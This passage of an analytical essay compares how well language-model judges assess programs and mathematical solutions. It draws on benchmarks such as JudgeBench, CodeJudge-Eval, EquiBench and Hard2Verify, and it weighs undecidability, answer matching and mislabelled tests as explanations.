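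Language models do accept programs with faults of this sort. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CodeJudge-Eval*, an early test of code judges, describe a problem that asks for the number up to x whose digits have the largest sum. The candidate program usually lowers the first digit that is not a 9 and turns all the digits after it into 9s. This works for the problem statement's two examples, turning 100 into 99 and 521 into 499. But it also turns 199 into 99, which lowers the digit sum from 19 to 18. A model that had written a correct program for this problem accepted the faulty one.

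### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to offer a deeper reason why programs are hard to judge. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. One such property is "returns the largest sum for every list".

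A perfect checker for the largest-sum problem cannot exist, because we could use it to find out whether any given program ever stops. We would write a new program that first runs the given one, discards its result, and then solves the largest-sum problem correctly. The new program is correct exactly when the given one stops, so checking the new program would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

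A similar limit applies to program equivalence, the question of whether two programs give the same output on every input. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), whose *EquiBench* tests the ability to judge equivalence, note that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every pair of programs.

These results do not explain why judges fail on short contest programs. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, including programs built to defeat it, but a judge assesses one short program at a time. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that the question is undecidable in general but can be answered for much real code. The corrected largest-sum function, for instance, can be shown to work on lists of every length. The best run ending at a given number either extends the best run ending one place earlier or starts at that number, so `current`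 is always right. Every run ends somewhere, so the largest value of `current` is the answer.

Contest problems also limit input size and running time, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A computer could in principle run the program on every legal input and stop each run at the time limit, but there are too many inputs to do this in practice. There are about 10³³ lists of ten integers between −1,000 and 1,000, and a computer that tried a billion lists a second would need more than 10¹⁶ years.

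Mathematics has the same kind of limit, since no procedure can decide the truth of every statement about whole numbers. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to expect judges to do worse on code than on mathematics. o3-mini chose the correct program in all 42 of JudgeBench's coding pairs, so it evidently did not need a general procedure for deciding whether programs are correct.

### Understanding, finding the input and tracing

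A judge that reads a program without running it has to understand what the problem asks, think of an input on which the program might fail, and work out what the program does with that input. For the largest-sum function, it has to notice the words "one or more", because the program would be correct if the problem allowed an empty run with a sum of 0. It then has to think of a list with only negative numbers and follow `best` through the loop. A judge that fails at any of these steps is likely to accept the faulty program, and its verdict alone won't show which step went wrong.

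In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, then examined mistakes by hand to find their causes. They attributed 37% of the false acceptances to wrong behaviour that the judge missed, such as the lack of a check that the description explicitly asked for. Another 32% came from missing context, where the judge lacked the information that the function had to use particular code from elsewhere. In 27%, the description itself was ambiguous. Contest problems usually have more exact requirements and need no outside code, so unclear specifications probably explain less of the failure on JudgeBench.

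Finding the right input seems to be a separate skill from understanding the problem. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked models to write test inputs for 200 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The expected outputs came from the official solution, because models get an output wrong in most of the complete tests they write. A model succeeded on a problem only if its inputs exposed every incorrect human program that the official tests had caught.

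The AtCoder beginner contest problems in this set run from A, the easiest, to F. The models' ability to solve the problems fell steadily from A to F, but their success at finding inputs dipped at C and D and then recovered. Zhang and colleagues think the dip occurred because C and D have the most edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list or the largest number allowed). On E and F, the main difficulty is choosing the right algorithm.

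Giving the models a correct human explanation of how to solve the problem barely improved the test inputs, while giving them a correct human program improved the inputs a lot, especially on the hardest problems. Apparently, a model can have a correct method for solving a problem and still fail to identify where a program for it is likely to break.

Models also tend to forget the same cases. Zhang and colleagues compared incorrect programs by the tests each one passed and failed, using a measure of similarity. If two programs get the same result on a share s of the tests, their similarity is

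2s − 1

and most pairs of incorrect programs written by models scored above 0.8, which means they agreed on more than 90% of the tests. Incorrect programs written by people were much more varied. If solvers overlook the same edge cases, a judge built in a similar way may well overlook them too, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure this link directly.

A judge that doesn't run the program must then trace it on the chosen input by reasoning. In RM-Bench's `round` example, the bug is plain once the judge works out that Python rounds 14.5 to 14. The largest-sum loop updates two variables for each number, so tracing it takes 20 updates for ten numbers and 200,000 for 100,000 numbers. Short counterexamples spare the judge most of that work when the bug is a wrong output. When the program is too slow, the failing inputs are inherently long, so the judge has to estimate the number of steps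 instead of following them.

Researchers test tracing by giving a model a program and one input and asking for the output. But a right answer can be a lucky guess or a recollection of a similar program. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) checks for this, using 479 contest programs and 800 short functions, by making one small change to a program that leaves all its outputs the same and asking the model again. A model that follows the code should give the same prediction for both versions.

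### Small changes to correct programs

Crupi and colleagues ran a similar check on judges, but also included changes that introduce faults. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had accepted and made two new versions of each: a mutant, which is a copy with one small fault inserted automatically by a program, and a rewrite that behaves the same as the original, for example with a `for` loop turned into an equivalent `while` loop. A judge that had analyzed the original correctly should reject the mutant and accept the rewrite.

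Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4 rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4 also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% of those in Python, while GPT-3.5 rejected about half. GPT-4 could often tell the two kinds of change apart, but its 97% is less impressive given how many harmless Python rewrites it also rejected. The choice of functions may exaggerate this weakness, because both judges had accepted every original and so any change in verdict had to be a rejection. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a test of program equivalence.

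A newer study, *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite result on mutants. Judges scored the quality of programs for tasks from HumanEval-X, a set of short programming tasks in several languages. The judges, especially the larger ones, did well on programs that models had written, but they failed to distinguish correct solutions from versions with a minimal mutation.

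Fedrushkov and colleagues compared these scores with a simpler measure, the probability that a model assigns to the program's text after reading the task. This measure was less useful for programs written by models, but it was consistently higher for the correct solution than for its mutant. The difference may arise because the correct solutions have been public for years and the model saw their exact wording in training. It could also mean that the model detected the fault but couldn't use that information as a judge.

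The two studies gave judges different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Crupi and colleagues had judges label code as correct or wrong. A judge that gives a quality score may well give both versions top marks, since nearly all of the code is the same and equally good. The mutations may also have differed in severity. Replacing `max` with `min` in the largest-sum function would break it on most lists, and a judge could notice that without looking for unusual inputs. Changing the starting value from the first number to 0 is just as small an edit, but it affects only lists of negative numbers. If the all-inputs argument is right, judges will miss the second kind far more often, but we can't see that difference in an average over all mutants.

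### Comparing two programs on every input

Tests of program equivalence come closer to isolating the all-inputs problem. If we know that one of two programs is correct, and each input has a single right output, then the other program is correct exactly when it is equivalent to the first. The correct program replaces a written specification, but the judge still has to consider every legal input.

Li and colleagues tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs fall into six categories. In one, the equivalent programs differ only in their variable names, and the best accuracy was 91.2%. In another, they use different algorithms, such as computing Fibonacci numbers with a loop or with a function that calls itself. The best model overall, o3-mini, averaged 78.0%. The highest scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%.

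Some of this difficulty comes from the unusual code in EquiBench, which includes programs for graphics processors and low-level machine instructions. The graphics programs average 437 lines. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge a 15-line Python function.

Contest programs provide a fairer comparison. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, used C++, Java and Python programs that people had submitted to 500 contest problems. They asked nine models whether pairs of these programs were equivalent. In each pair, either both programs had passed all the tests or only one had. These are the results on same-language pairs for o4-mini, the OpenAI reasoning model that did best.

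| Language | Accuracy on equivalent pairs | Accuracy on non-equivalent pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Java | 84% | 89% | 86.5% |
| Python | 80% | 93% | 86.5% |

The same model scored 97% on SeqCoBench, a collection of automatically edited program pairs whose programs average about eight lines. On harder contest problems, o4-mini more often called two programs equivalent when they were not. We would expect this error from the all-inputs argument, since a judge that fails to find a difference will assume there is none. Sun and colleagues also read 81 cases that the model persistently got wrong. Some mistakes came from a lack of relevant knowledge, and others from misreading the code or concluding too early.

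The figures for equivalent pairs need some caution, because two programs that pass the same tests may still differ on another input. If they do, o4-mini would lose a point for correctly calling them different. The model also gave different answers when Sun and colleagues repeated the same question under the same settings, so it must have been able to judge some of these pairs correctly but did not do so every time.

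### Verdicts on whole programs

CodeJudge-Eval shows that the models of 2024 did poorly at judging a single program. Zhao and colleagues took 457 problems with many tests each, ran programs written by 16 models on those tests, and kept 1,860 programs with a variety of faults. In the easiest version of the task, the judge had to choose between "correct", "does not compile" and "has some other error".

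About 81% of the programs belonged in the last group, so a judge that always chose that group would score about 81%. GPT-4o scored 84.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80.1%. Because of this imbalance, Zhao and colleagues prefer macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. On this measure, Claude scored 50.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o 38.2, compared with 25.7 for random guessing.

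The hardest version has nine labels, which separate wrong outputs, crashes, timeouts and their combinations. The best macro F1 was 19.1, compared with 10.8 for guessing. To say that a program gives wrong outputs but never crashes or runs too long, the judge has to consider all the test inputs, even after it has found one that fails.

Zhao and colleagues then compared judging programs with writing them. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 120 of the problems but judged other models' programs accurately on only 31 of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 107 and 36. The models had to judge about four programs per problem but write only one, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, but it agrees with what Tan and colleagues found on JudgeBench.

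The evidence on whether harder problems make programs harder to judge is mixed. GPT-4o's macro F1 was higher on competition problems (47.5) than on introductory ones (38.9), but Zhang and colleagues found that judges of human-written programs became less accurate as the problems got harder. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* also reports that judges struggle more on harder problems. The all-inputs argument fits either finding, because a program for an easy problem, such as the largest sum, can still have a bug that shows up only on inputs missing from the examples or the tests. A better test of the argument would sort incorrect programs by the share of inputs on which they fail and check whether judges miss more of those that rarely fail.

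More recent models still do badly when they have to answer immediately. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, by having them judge their own programs with a single word, "Yes" or "No". Balanced accuracy was the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of incorrect programs rejected, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The two models scored between 57.2% and 74.4%, depending on the programming language and problem set.

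Campos and colleagues also looked for better information inside the models by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether a program is correct. They measured how often a probe or another such signal gave a correct program a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe for Qwen3-Coder got a high 0.886, but a probe that read the activations before the model had written any code got 0.891. That earlier probe had information about the problem but could not have had any about the program.

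Much of what the probes had learned was therefore which problems the model tends to fail. When both programs were for the same problem, the Qwen3-Coder probe scored only 0.553. The gpt-oss probe did much better on such pairs, scoring 0.772, but fell to 0.609 on programs in a language it had not seen in training. For both models, all the methods for scoring individual programs got between 0.58 and 0.64 on same-problem pairs after a change of language. A developer choosing the best of ten programs for one problem needs to make this same comparison, so these signals would be of little help.

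A judge limited to a one-word answer can't write out a trace, so this experiment mostly measures what a judge can tell at a glance. When Campos and colleagues let gpt-oss reason first, usually for about 1,100 tokens, its balanced accuracy on 498 programs rose from 62.4% to 67.8%. The average of its error rates on correct and incorrect programs was still almost a third.

### Why solvers do not have the same trouble

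The all-inputs argument also applies to solvers, whose programs must work on every legal input. Yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better at writing the programs in JudgeBench than at judging them, so the number of possible inputs alone cannot explain the difference.

A likely reason is that the solver can choose its own method. A programmer who always starts `best` at the first number will handle negative lists correctly without thinking about them. A judge has to check whatever the solver chose, including unusual starting values and shortcuts that may be unsafe, so it has to think about cases that a careful solver can avoid.

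Memory may help solvers as well. Zhao and colleagues point out that the contest site Codeforces published about 9,800 problems in 14 years but received 270 million programs, about 27,500 per problem. A model could remember one correct solution to each problem from its training, but it could hardly remember the verdict on every submitted program. Judging an unfamiliar program is more likely to require analysis.

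In pairwise judging, comparing the two programs can help the judge think of an input on which one of them fails. If one program starts `best` at 0 and the other starts it at the first number, the difference suggests which lists to check. If the programs use different algorithms, the comparison gives no such hint, and the judge has to examine each one separately.

### Long maths arguments also hide errors

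A mathematical proof about all whole numbers also has to be right in every case, and like a program, it can fail on one that its author never considered. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, and someone who tried only those might conclude that it always does. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

School maths has hidden cases too. A student who solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x gets x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0. Zero doesn't appear in the working, so a reader has to think of it, much as a judge of code has to think of a list of negative numbers. A reader is also more likely to miss a false step in a long argument. When judges in DeltaBench had to find the errors in long chains of reasoning, they did worse on maths than on programming.

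This objection shows that maths as a whole is not easier to check than code. It applies less to the comparisons in JudgeBench and RM-Bench, because their maths problems ask for a final answer. The student's oversight changes the answer from "0 and 3" to "3", so the mistake is visible in the result. The oversight in the largest-sum function doesn't show until somebody gives the function a list of negative numbers. A judge of maths can also miss an error that leaves the final answer unchanged and still give the right verdict.

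If this explanation is right, the gap in judges' accuracy between maths and code should shrink or disappear when the maths consists of general proofs, which must hold in every case, just as a program must be right on every input.

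## Second explanation: a maths answer can be checked by solving the problem again

Tan and colleagues suggest that judges did better in maths because logical errors are easier to spot there than in programs. Another possible reason is that a judge can solve a maths problem itself and compare its answer with the candidates' answers. For example, to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 7, it can take the 142 multiples of 7 up to 999 and subtract the 14 up to 99, which leaves 128. If one candidate ends in 128 and the other in 129, the judge can pick 128 without finding the error in the other solution.

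Proofs can help distinguish the two explanations because they have no final value to compare. A judge that is good at spotting errors in maths should also do well on proofs, while a judge that mostly solves the problem again and compares answers should lose much of its advantage.

### How far matching can take a judge

Suppose a judge can solve 60% of the problems. When it solves one, its answer matches the correct candidate's, so it chooses correctly. When it fails, suppose it gets the same wrong answer as the incorrect candidate a quarter of the time, and otherwise gets a third answer and guesses. A quarter is what chance would give in a five-option multiple-choice contest such as the AMC 12, because each problem has four wrong answers.

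| Judge's own answer, in 100 pairs | Pairs | Correct choices, pair shown once | Correct choices in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| wrong, same as the incorrect candidate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong, same as neither candidate | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 67.5 |

If the judge sees each pair once, it scores 75%, which is 15 points above its score as a solver, and all 15 points come from lucky guesses. If it has to choose correctly in both orders and guesses afresh each time, it scores 67.5%. For a judge that solves a share s of the problems and, when wrong, matches the incorrect candidate a share m of the time, the two scores are

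s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/2 and s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/4.

We can compare this with the maths results in JudgeBench, where four models both solved the problems and judged the pairs. The expected scores below still use m = 1/4. The lower end of each range is the score if the judge guesses independently for each order of the two candidates, and the upper end is the score if it picks the same candidate in both orders.

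| Model | Score as solver | Expected as judge, from matching alone | Actual score as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 66.6–74.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 68.1–75.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (corrected) | 67.9% | 73.9–79.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 49.2–60.9% | 64.3% |

With 56 pairs, each actual score has a standard error of about 6 points, so matching and guessing could account for the results of the first three models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than matching and guessing can explain. It may have found real errors in the candidates, or seeing two possible answers may have helped it solve problems it had failed on its own.

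GPT-4o may also have done more than match values. It wrote the incorrect candidates, so it probably repeats their mistakes more than a quarter of the time. If it repeats them half the time, its expected range drops to 64–69%, clearly below its actual 75%. The calculation shows that matching could produce most of the advantage in maths, but not that the judges worked this way.

### Why the judge's own program settles less

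A judge can also write its own program before it reads the candidates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve most of JudgeBench's coding problems, so their own programs would usually have been right. The harder step is using a correct program to judge another one.

To find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, the judge might write a single loop, while the candidate splits the list in half, solves each half and combines the results. Both programs could be correct without sharing a line. The code alone doesn't give the judge final answers to compare, so it has to choose an input and work out what each program returns.

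Even then, a match means much less than it does in maths, where two answers that both end in 128 will get the same label. On the list 2, −5, 3, 1, a correct program and the faulty one that starts `best` at 0 both return 4, which shows only that they agree on that list.

If the judge could run code, it could run its own program and the one it is judging on thousands of lists and look for a difference. An execution-free judge has to compare the programs by reasoning, so most of its ability to solve the problem doesn't help it judge. This would explain why models that solved more of the coding problems than of the maths problems still judged the programs less well.

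### GPT-4o with and without its own answer

Some evidence on matching comes from Tan and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o with two prompts. Under the plain prompt, the judge must say which answer is better without any explanation, while under the Arena-Hard prompt it writes its own answer first.

| Category | Pairs | Correct with the plain prompt | Correct with its own answer first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
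| Knowledge | 154 | 68 | 78 | +10 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 47 | 53 | +6 |
| Maths | 56 | 37 | 42 | +5 |
| Coding | 42 | 26 | 25 | −1 |

In maths, GPT-4o's score rose from 66% to 75%, while in coding it fell from 62% to 60%. The knowledge questions are multiple-choice and the reasoning puzzles also have short answers, so GPT-4o improved in all three categories where it could match a value, but not in coding, where it couldn't. With the plain prompt, its maths and coding scores were only 4 points apart, so most of the 15.5-point gap appeared once the judge could write out an answer.

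These are small numbers, though. Even if the second prompt turned five maths pairs from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a result this one-sided would happen by chance about one time in 16.

The prompt that bars the judge from explaining its choice also stops it from writing out a check of the candidates' steps. The improvement in maths could therefore come from the judge getting better at finding errors in those steps, rather than from solving the problem itself. To separate these explanations, a study would need to let the judge reason under both prompts but have it solve the problem first under only one.

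### Judges that write nothing down

Some judges did much better in maths than in coding even though they wrote no working. The five reward models in JudgeBench return only a number, so they cannot solve the problem in writing and compare the result.

The two judges that the company Skywork trained from Llama models show the same pattern. Their instructions tell them to output only the letter of the better answer.

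These results are hard to explain by matching. A model can do some calculation internally, but it probably can't work through a whole competition problem that way. More likely, these judges detect signs of an error as they read, such as an equation that does not follow from the one before. They may also have learned which kinds of solution tend to be right. In either case, they get useful information from the candidate's working that they apparently fail to get from a program.

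### An error visible in the working

Some errors in maths are easy to see. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who sells 3/5 of his land and has 12.8 hectares left. The question is how much he had at first. One candidate writes 3/5 x = 12.8 and gets 20.8 hectares. The other works out that 2/5 of the land was left and gets 32. The judge chose 32 and explained that the first candidate had set up the wrong equation, because the 12.8 hectares are the 2/5 that the man kept.

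The judge could find this mistake by comparing one line with the problem statement. But its explanation doesn't prove that it found the mistake before it chose. It may have solved the problem, got 32 and then looked for a reason to reject 20.8.

The judge could also have checked each answer by putting it back into the word problem. Selling 3/5 of 20.8 hectares leaves 8.32, which is wrong, while selling 3/5 of 32 leaves the correct 12.8. Many maths answers can be checked this way, and it is often quicker than solving the problem. The nearest equivalent for a program is to trace it on an example from the problem statement, but that doesn't reveal a bug that only affects other inputs.

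Stephan and colleagues tested eight models as judges on three sets of final-answer problems. They also had the models solve the problems, so their judging and solving can be compared. The judge saw two answers and had to decide whether both were right, both were wrong, only the first was right, or only the second was right, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the four largest judges on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the two hardest levels of MATH. The judging scores cover only cases where exactly one answer was right.

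| Judge | GSM8K: solved | GSM8K: judged correctly | MATH: solved | MATH: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.3% | 78.2% | 47.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 64.1% | 73.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 76.9% | 64.5% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.0% | 52.3% | 38.8% | 41.8% |

The solving and judging scores cover different selections of problems, so we can't subtract one from the other, but we can compare the judges with each other. The best solver was not the best judge. We would expect it to be if judges simply solved each problem and checked whether the answers matched. Qwen 2.5 72B solved more problems than Qwen 2.5 14B in both sets, but the 14B model judged better by 9 to 13 points. Llama 3.1 70B solved far fewer MATH problems than Qwen 2.5 72B but judged them slightly better.

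The judges often chose the stronger model's answer. When Qwen 2.5 14B was right on a MATH problem and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly 95% of the time. When Gemma was right on a GSM8K problem and Qwen was wrong, Llama judged correctly only 15% of the time, although that figure comes from only 20 cases.

Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models mislead the judge by writing more convincingly. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from the candidates' word choice or grammatical patterns. The classifiers were right 70–75% of the time. There were four possible verdicts, but the judges chose "both correct" in at least half of all cases, so always predicting that verdict would be right about half the time.

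Matching could also explain this bias. When a strong solver gets a problem wrong, the judge will often get it wrong too, and the two may make the same mistake. The solver's wrong answer would then match the judge's own, without style influencing the judge.

Stephan and colleagues also compared judging with explicitly matching answers. They had the judge model solve the problem itself, then took a majority vote among its answer and the two candidates' answers. For each of the four largest judges, this vote did at least as well on average as the judge's choices. Reading the candidates' working was therefore no more useful to these judges, on average, than their own final answer. If a developer's problems have final answers that can be compared, it makes sense to use the second model as another solver instead of as a judge.

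### Proofs have no value to match

Proofs are the best test of the two explanations, because a judge can't establish that a candidate's proof is sound by proving the theorem itself. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can be as different as two correct programs.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions held in 2024 or later, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, which don't have a short final answer. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

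A judge had to label each step "correct" or "incorrect", and it accepted a solution only if it labelled every step "correct". Pandit and colleagues report two kinds of average, from which we can work out the underlying counts. The experts found 42 solutions fully correct and 158 flawed.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | Flawed solutions with the first error located (of 158) |
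|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 126 | 81 |
| o3 | 38 | 120 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 | 26 | 6 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, both ordinary models, each accepted roughly four out of five flawed solutions, even though models of this kind had a clear advantage in maths on JudgeBench. GPT-4.1 judged 73 of the 200 solutions correctly, while a judge that rejected everything would have got 158 right. This is strong evidence that errors in maths are not easy to identify in general.

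The lack of final values is only one possible reason, because Hard2Verify is also much harder. Its problems come from olympiads, and the models that wrote its solutions were far stronger than GPT-4o, so their mistakes are probably subtler. Pandit and colleagues compare it with ProcessBench, an earlier test in which judges look for the first error in solutions that mostly end in a single answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 out of 100 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. The difficulty and the type of problem both changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

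The strongest judges' results suggest that matching answers is not a complete explanation. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions and accepted 86% of the correct ones. At most 43 of the 200 solutions had a short answer to compare, so GPT-5 must have detected many faulty arguments.

But GPT-5 did not always reject a solution for the right reason. In 41 of the 148 flawed solutions it rejected, it placed the first error at a different step than the experts did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 62 of 143. Some of these disagreements may be about where a mistake begins. In other cases the judge probably marked a sound step as wrong, or missed the first error and found only a later one. A correct verdict on a proof is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the judge found the error.

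The errors that judges miss in proofs can resemble hidden bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed in one solution that an equality held at a single point, then treated it as true everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and left one out. The judge Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both steps. To catch either mistake, it had to find a value that the solution had not covered.

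### Do judges still beat solvers on proofs?

Pandit and colleagues had the three solvers judge their own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

This comparison is easy for the judge to win. If 6 of the 10 steps in a solution are right, a judge that accepts everything labels 6 of 10 steps correctly, matching the solver. A judge that catches even one faulty step without rejecting a good one beats the solver.

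Whole solutions allow a stricter comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, which leaves 38 out of 128, or 30%, for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together. As judges of all 200 solutions, GPT-5 was right about 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 89%. Rejecting every solution would score 79%, so these figures overstate how well the models judge. Still, GPT-5 accepted most of the correct solutions and rejected nearly all the flawed ones, even though most of the solutions that it and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote were flawed.

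For the strongest models, then, judging a proof seems easier than writing one, even when there is no final answer to compare. On the programming problems in JudgeBench, models did worse as judges than as solvers. The comparison between the two subjects is loose, however. One flawed step makes a whole proof count as wrong, which keeps the solvers' scores very low, and the models tested on proofs are a generation newer than those JudgeBench compared as solvers and judges.

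A judge may still need some ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues observe that judges rank roughly in order of their strength as solvers, and that the weakest ones accept almost every step. A model that couldn't find a proof itself may be unable to identify which steps need justification.

### Smaller judges of proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) suggests that a judge of proofs can be considerably smaller than the best solvers. The study tested two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open ones. The models judged proofs of olympiad-level problems without a reference solution or a marking scheme. In two of the three collections of proofs, a proof counted as correct only if human graders had given it 7 points out of 7.

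The weakest model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 76.6% in balanced accuracy, which gives correct and flawed proofs equal weight. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%, only about 11 points higher. Naik and colleagues did not measure how well the six models solve these problems, but they point to other tests in which leading models are much better at solving problems than small ones.

The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did on average 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models. The average rates at which the two groups rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent when judging the same proof three times.

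Naik and colleagues read some of the false acceptances by the open model GPT-OSS-120B and describe two kinds of error. In one, the judge repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it. In the other, it found a gap in the proof, made up the missing argument itself and accepted the proof as if the solver had supplied that argument.

The second mistake shows that an ability to solve problems can get in a judge's way. A judge that repairs the working as it reads can still grade a final-answer problem, as long as it gets the right value, but when it grades a proof, it should report the gap it repaired. One prompt that Naik and colleagues developed uses this habit by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if any repairs were necessary.

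Telling the judge to be strict is not enough. Instructions to check each step rigorously cut false acceptances to near zero for most models, but also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points under these instructions.

To find out whether small models can identify the actual errors, Naik and colleagues ran an automated search for better prompts, which produced 12. Some have the model give a general verdict, with varying strictness, and others have it look for a particular kind of fault, such as a false lemma or a conclusion that doesn't follow. For at least 135 of 140 flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B identified the right error with at least one of these prompts. With the best single prompt, it did so for 108.

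This result probably overstates what the model can do on new proofs. The search refined the prompts on these same 140 proofs. Another language model had marked the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of them. With some of the prompts, the model also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

A second, more practical version called the judge 12 times with a mixture of general and specialised prompts, and accepted a proof only if at least eight verdicts were "correct". On one of the three collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Small models are evidently better at finding errors in proofs than their results with a single general prompt suggest.

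### How much of the maths advantage comes from matching?

Matching probably explains a good part of the advantage that ordinary models had in maths on JudgeBench. Their scores are mostly close to what matching would produce, GPT-4o's gap between maths and coding was small until it could write its own answer, and similar models did very badly on olympiad proofs. All of this evidence supports the explanation, though none of it is conclusive.

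The reward models can't write out a solution, so matching is a poor explanation for them. Tan and colleagues' suggestion that errors in maths are easier to identify is more plausible, at least on competition problems where the mistake appears somewhere in half a page of working. That claim should apply only to problems of this kind.

Studies of proofs don't show whether the gap between maths and code disappears when there is no value to match, because neither Pandit and colleagues nor Naik and colleagues tested their judges on programs. One model, gpt-oss-20b, allows a rough comparison between studies. Its balanced accuracy was 84% on whole solutions in Hard2Verify and 68% when Campos and colleagues had it reason about programs. But it was judging other models' proofs and its own programs, and it used its highest reasoning setting only on the proofs. Any of these differences could account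 for the 16 points.

A more direct test would use pairs of maths solutions that reach the same correct value, where only one has sound working. Matching the final value would not distinguish the two solutions, so a judge could do well only by finding the error. If ordinary models still judged these pairs better than pairs of programs, Tan and colleagues' suggestion would have much stronger support.

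## Third explanation: incomplete tests and unmatched problems distort the comparison

Part of the gap between code and maths may come from how researchers measured it. Test suites mislabel some programs and answer keys mislabel some maths answers, so a judge can lose a point for a correct judgement. JudgeBench also did not match its coding and maths problems for difficulty. Both explanations so far depend on correct labels and comparable problems.

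### What a wrong label does to a good judge

If the test suite has no list containing only negative numbers, the largest-sum program that starts `best` at 0 passes and gets the label "correct". A judge then loses a point if it notices the bug and rejects the program, and gains one if it misses the bug.

Suppose researchers test judges on 1,000 programs. Half are labelled "correct", but 8% of that half, or 40 programs, have a bug the tests missed. A perfect judge rejects all 40 and is marked wrong each time, so it scores 96%. It also appears to have a false-rejection rate of 8%, although it never rejected a correct program.

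An imperfect judge gets a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. If the judge's true accuracy is a, a share e of all labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1).

In the example e is 4%, because 40 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
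| 50% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 59.2% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 77.6% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 91.4% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 96.0% | 4.0 |

Wrong labels lower the scores of the best judges most, while a judge that guesses at random scores the same on average. The difference is probably larger with real programs, because a weak judge tends to overlook the same unusual inputs as the person who wrote the tests, so its wrong verdict matches the wrong label and is counted as correct.

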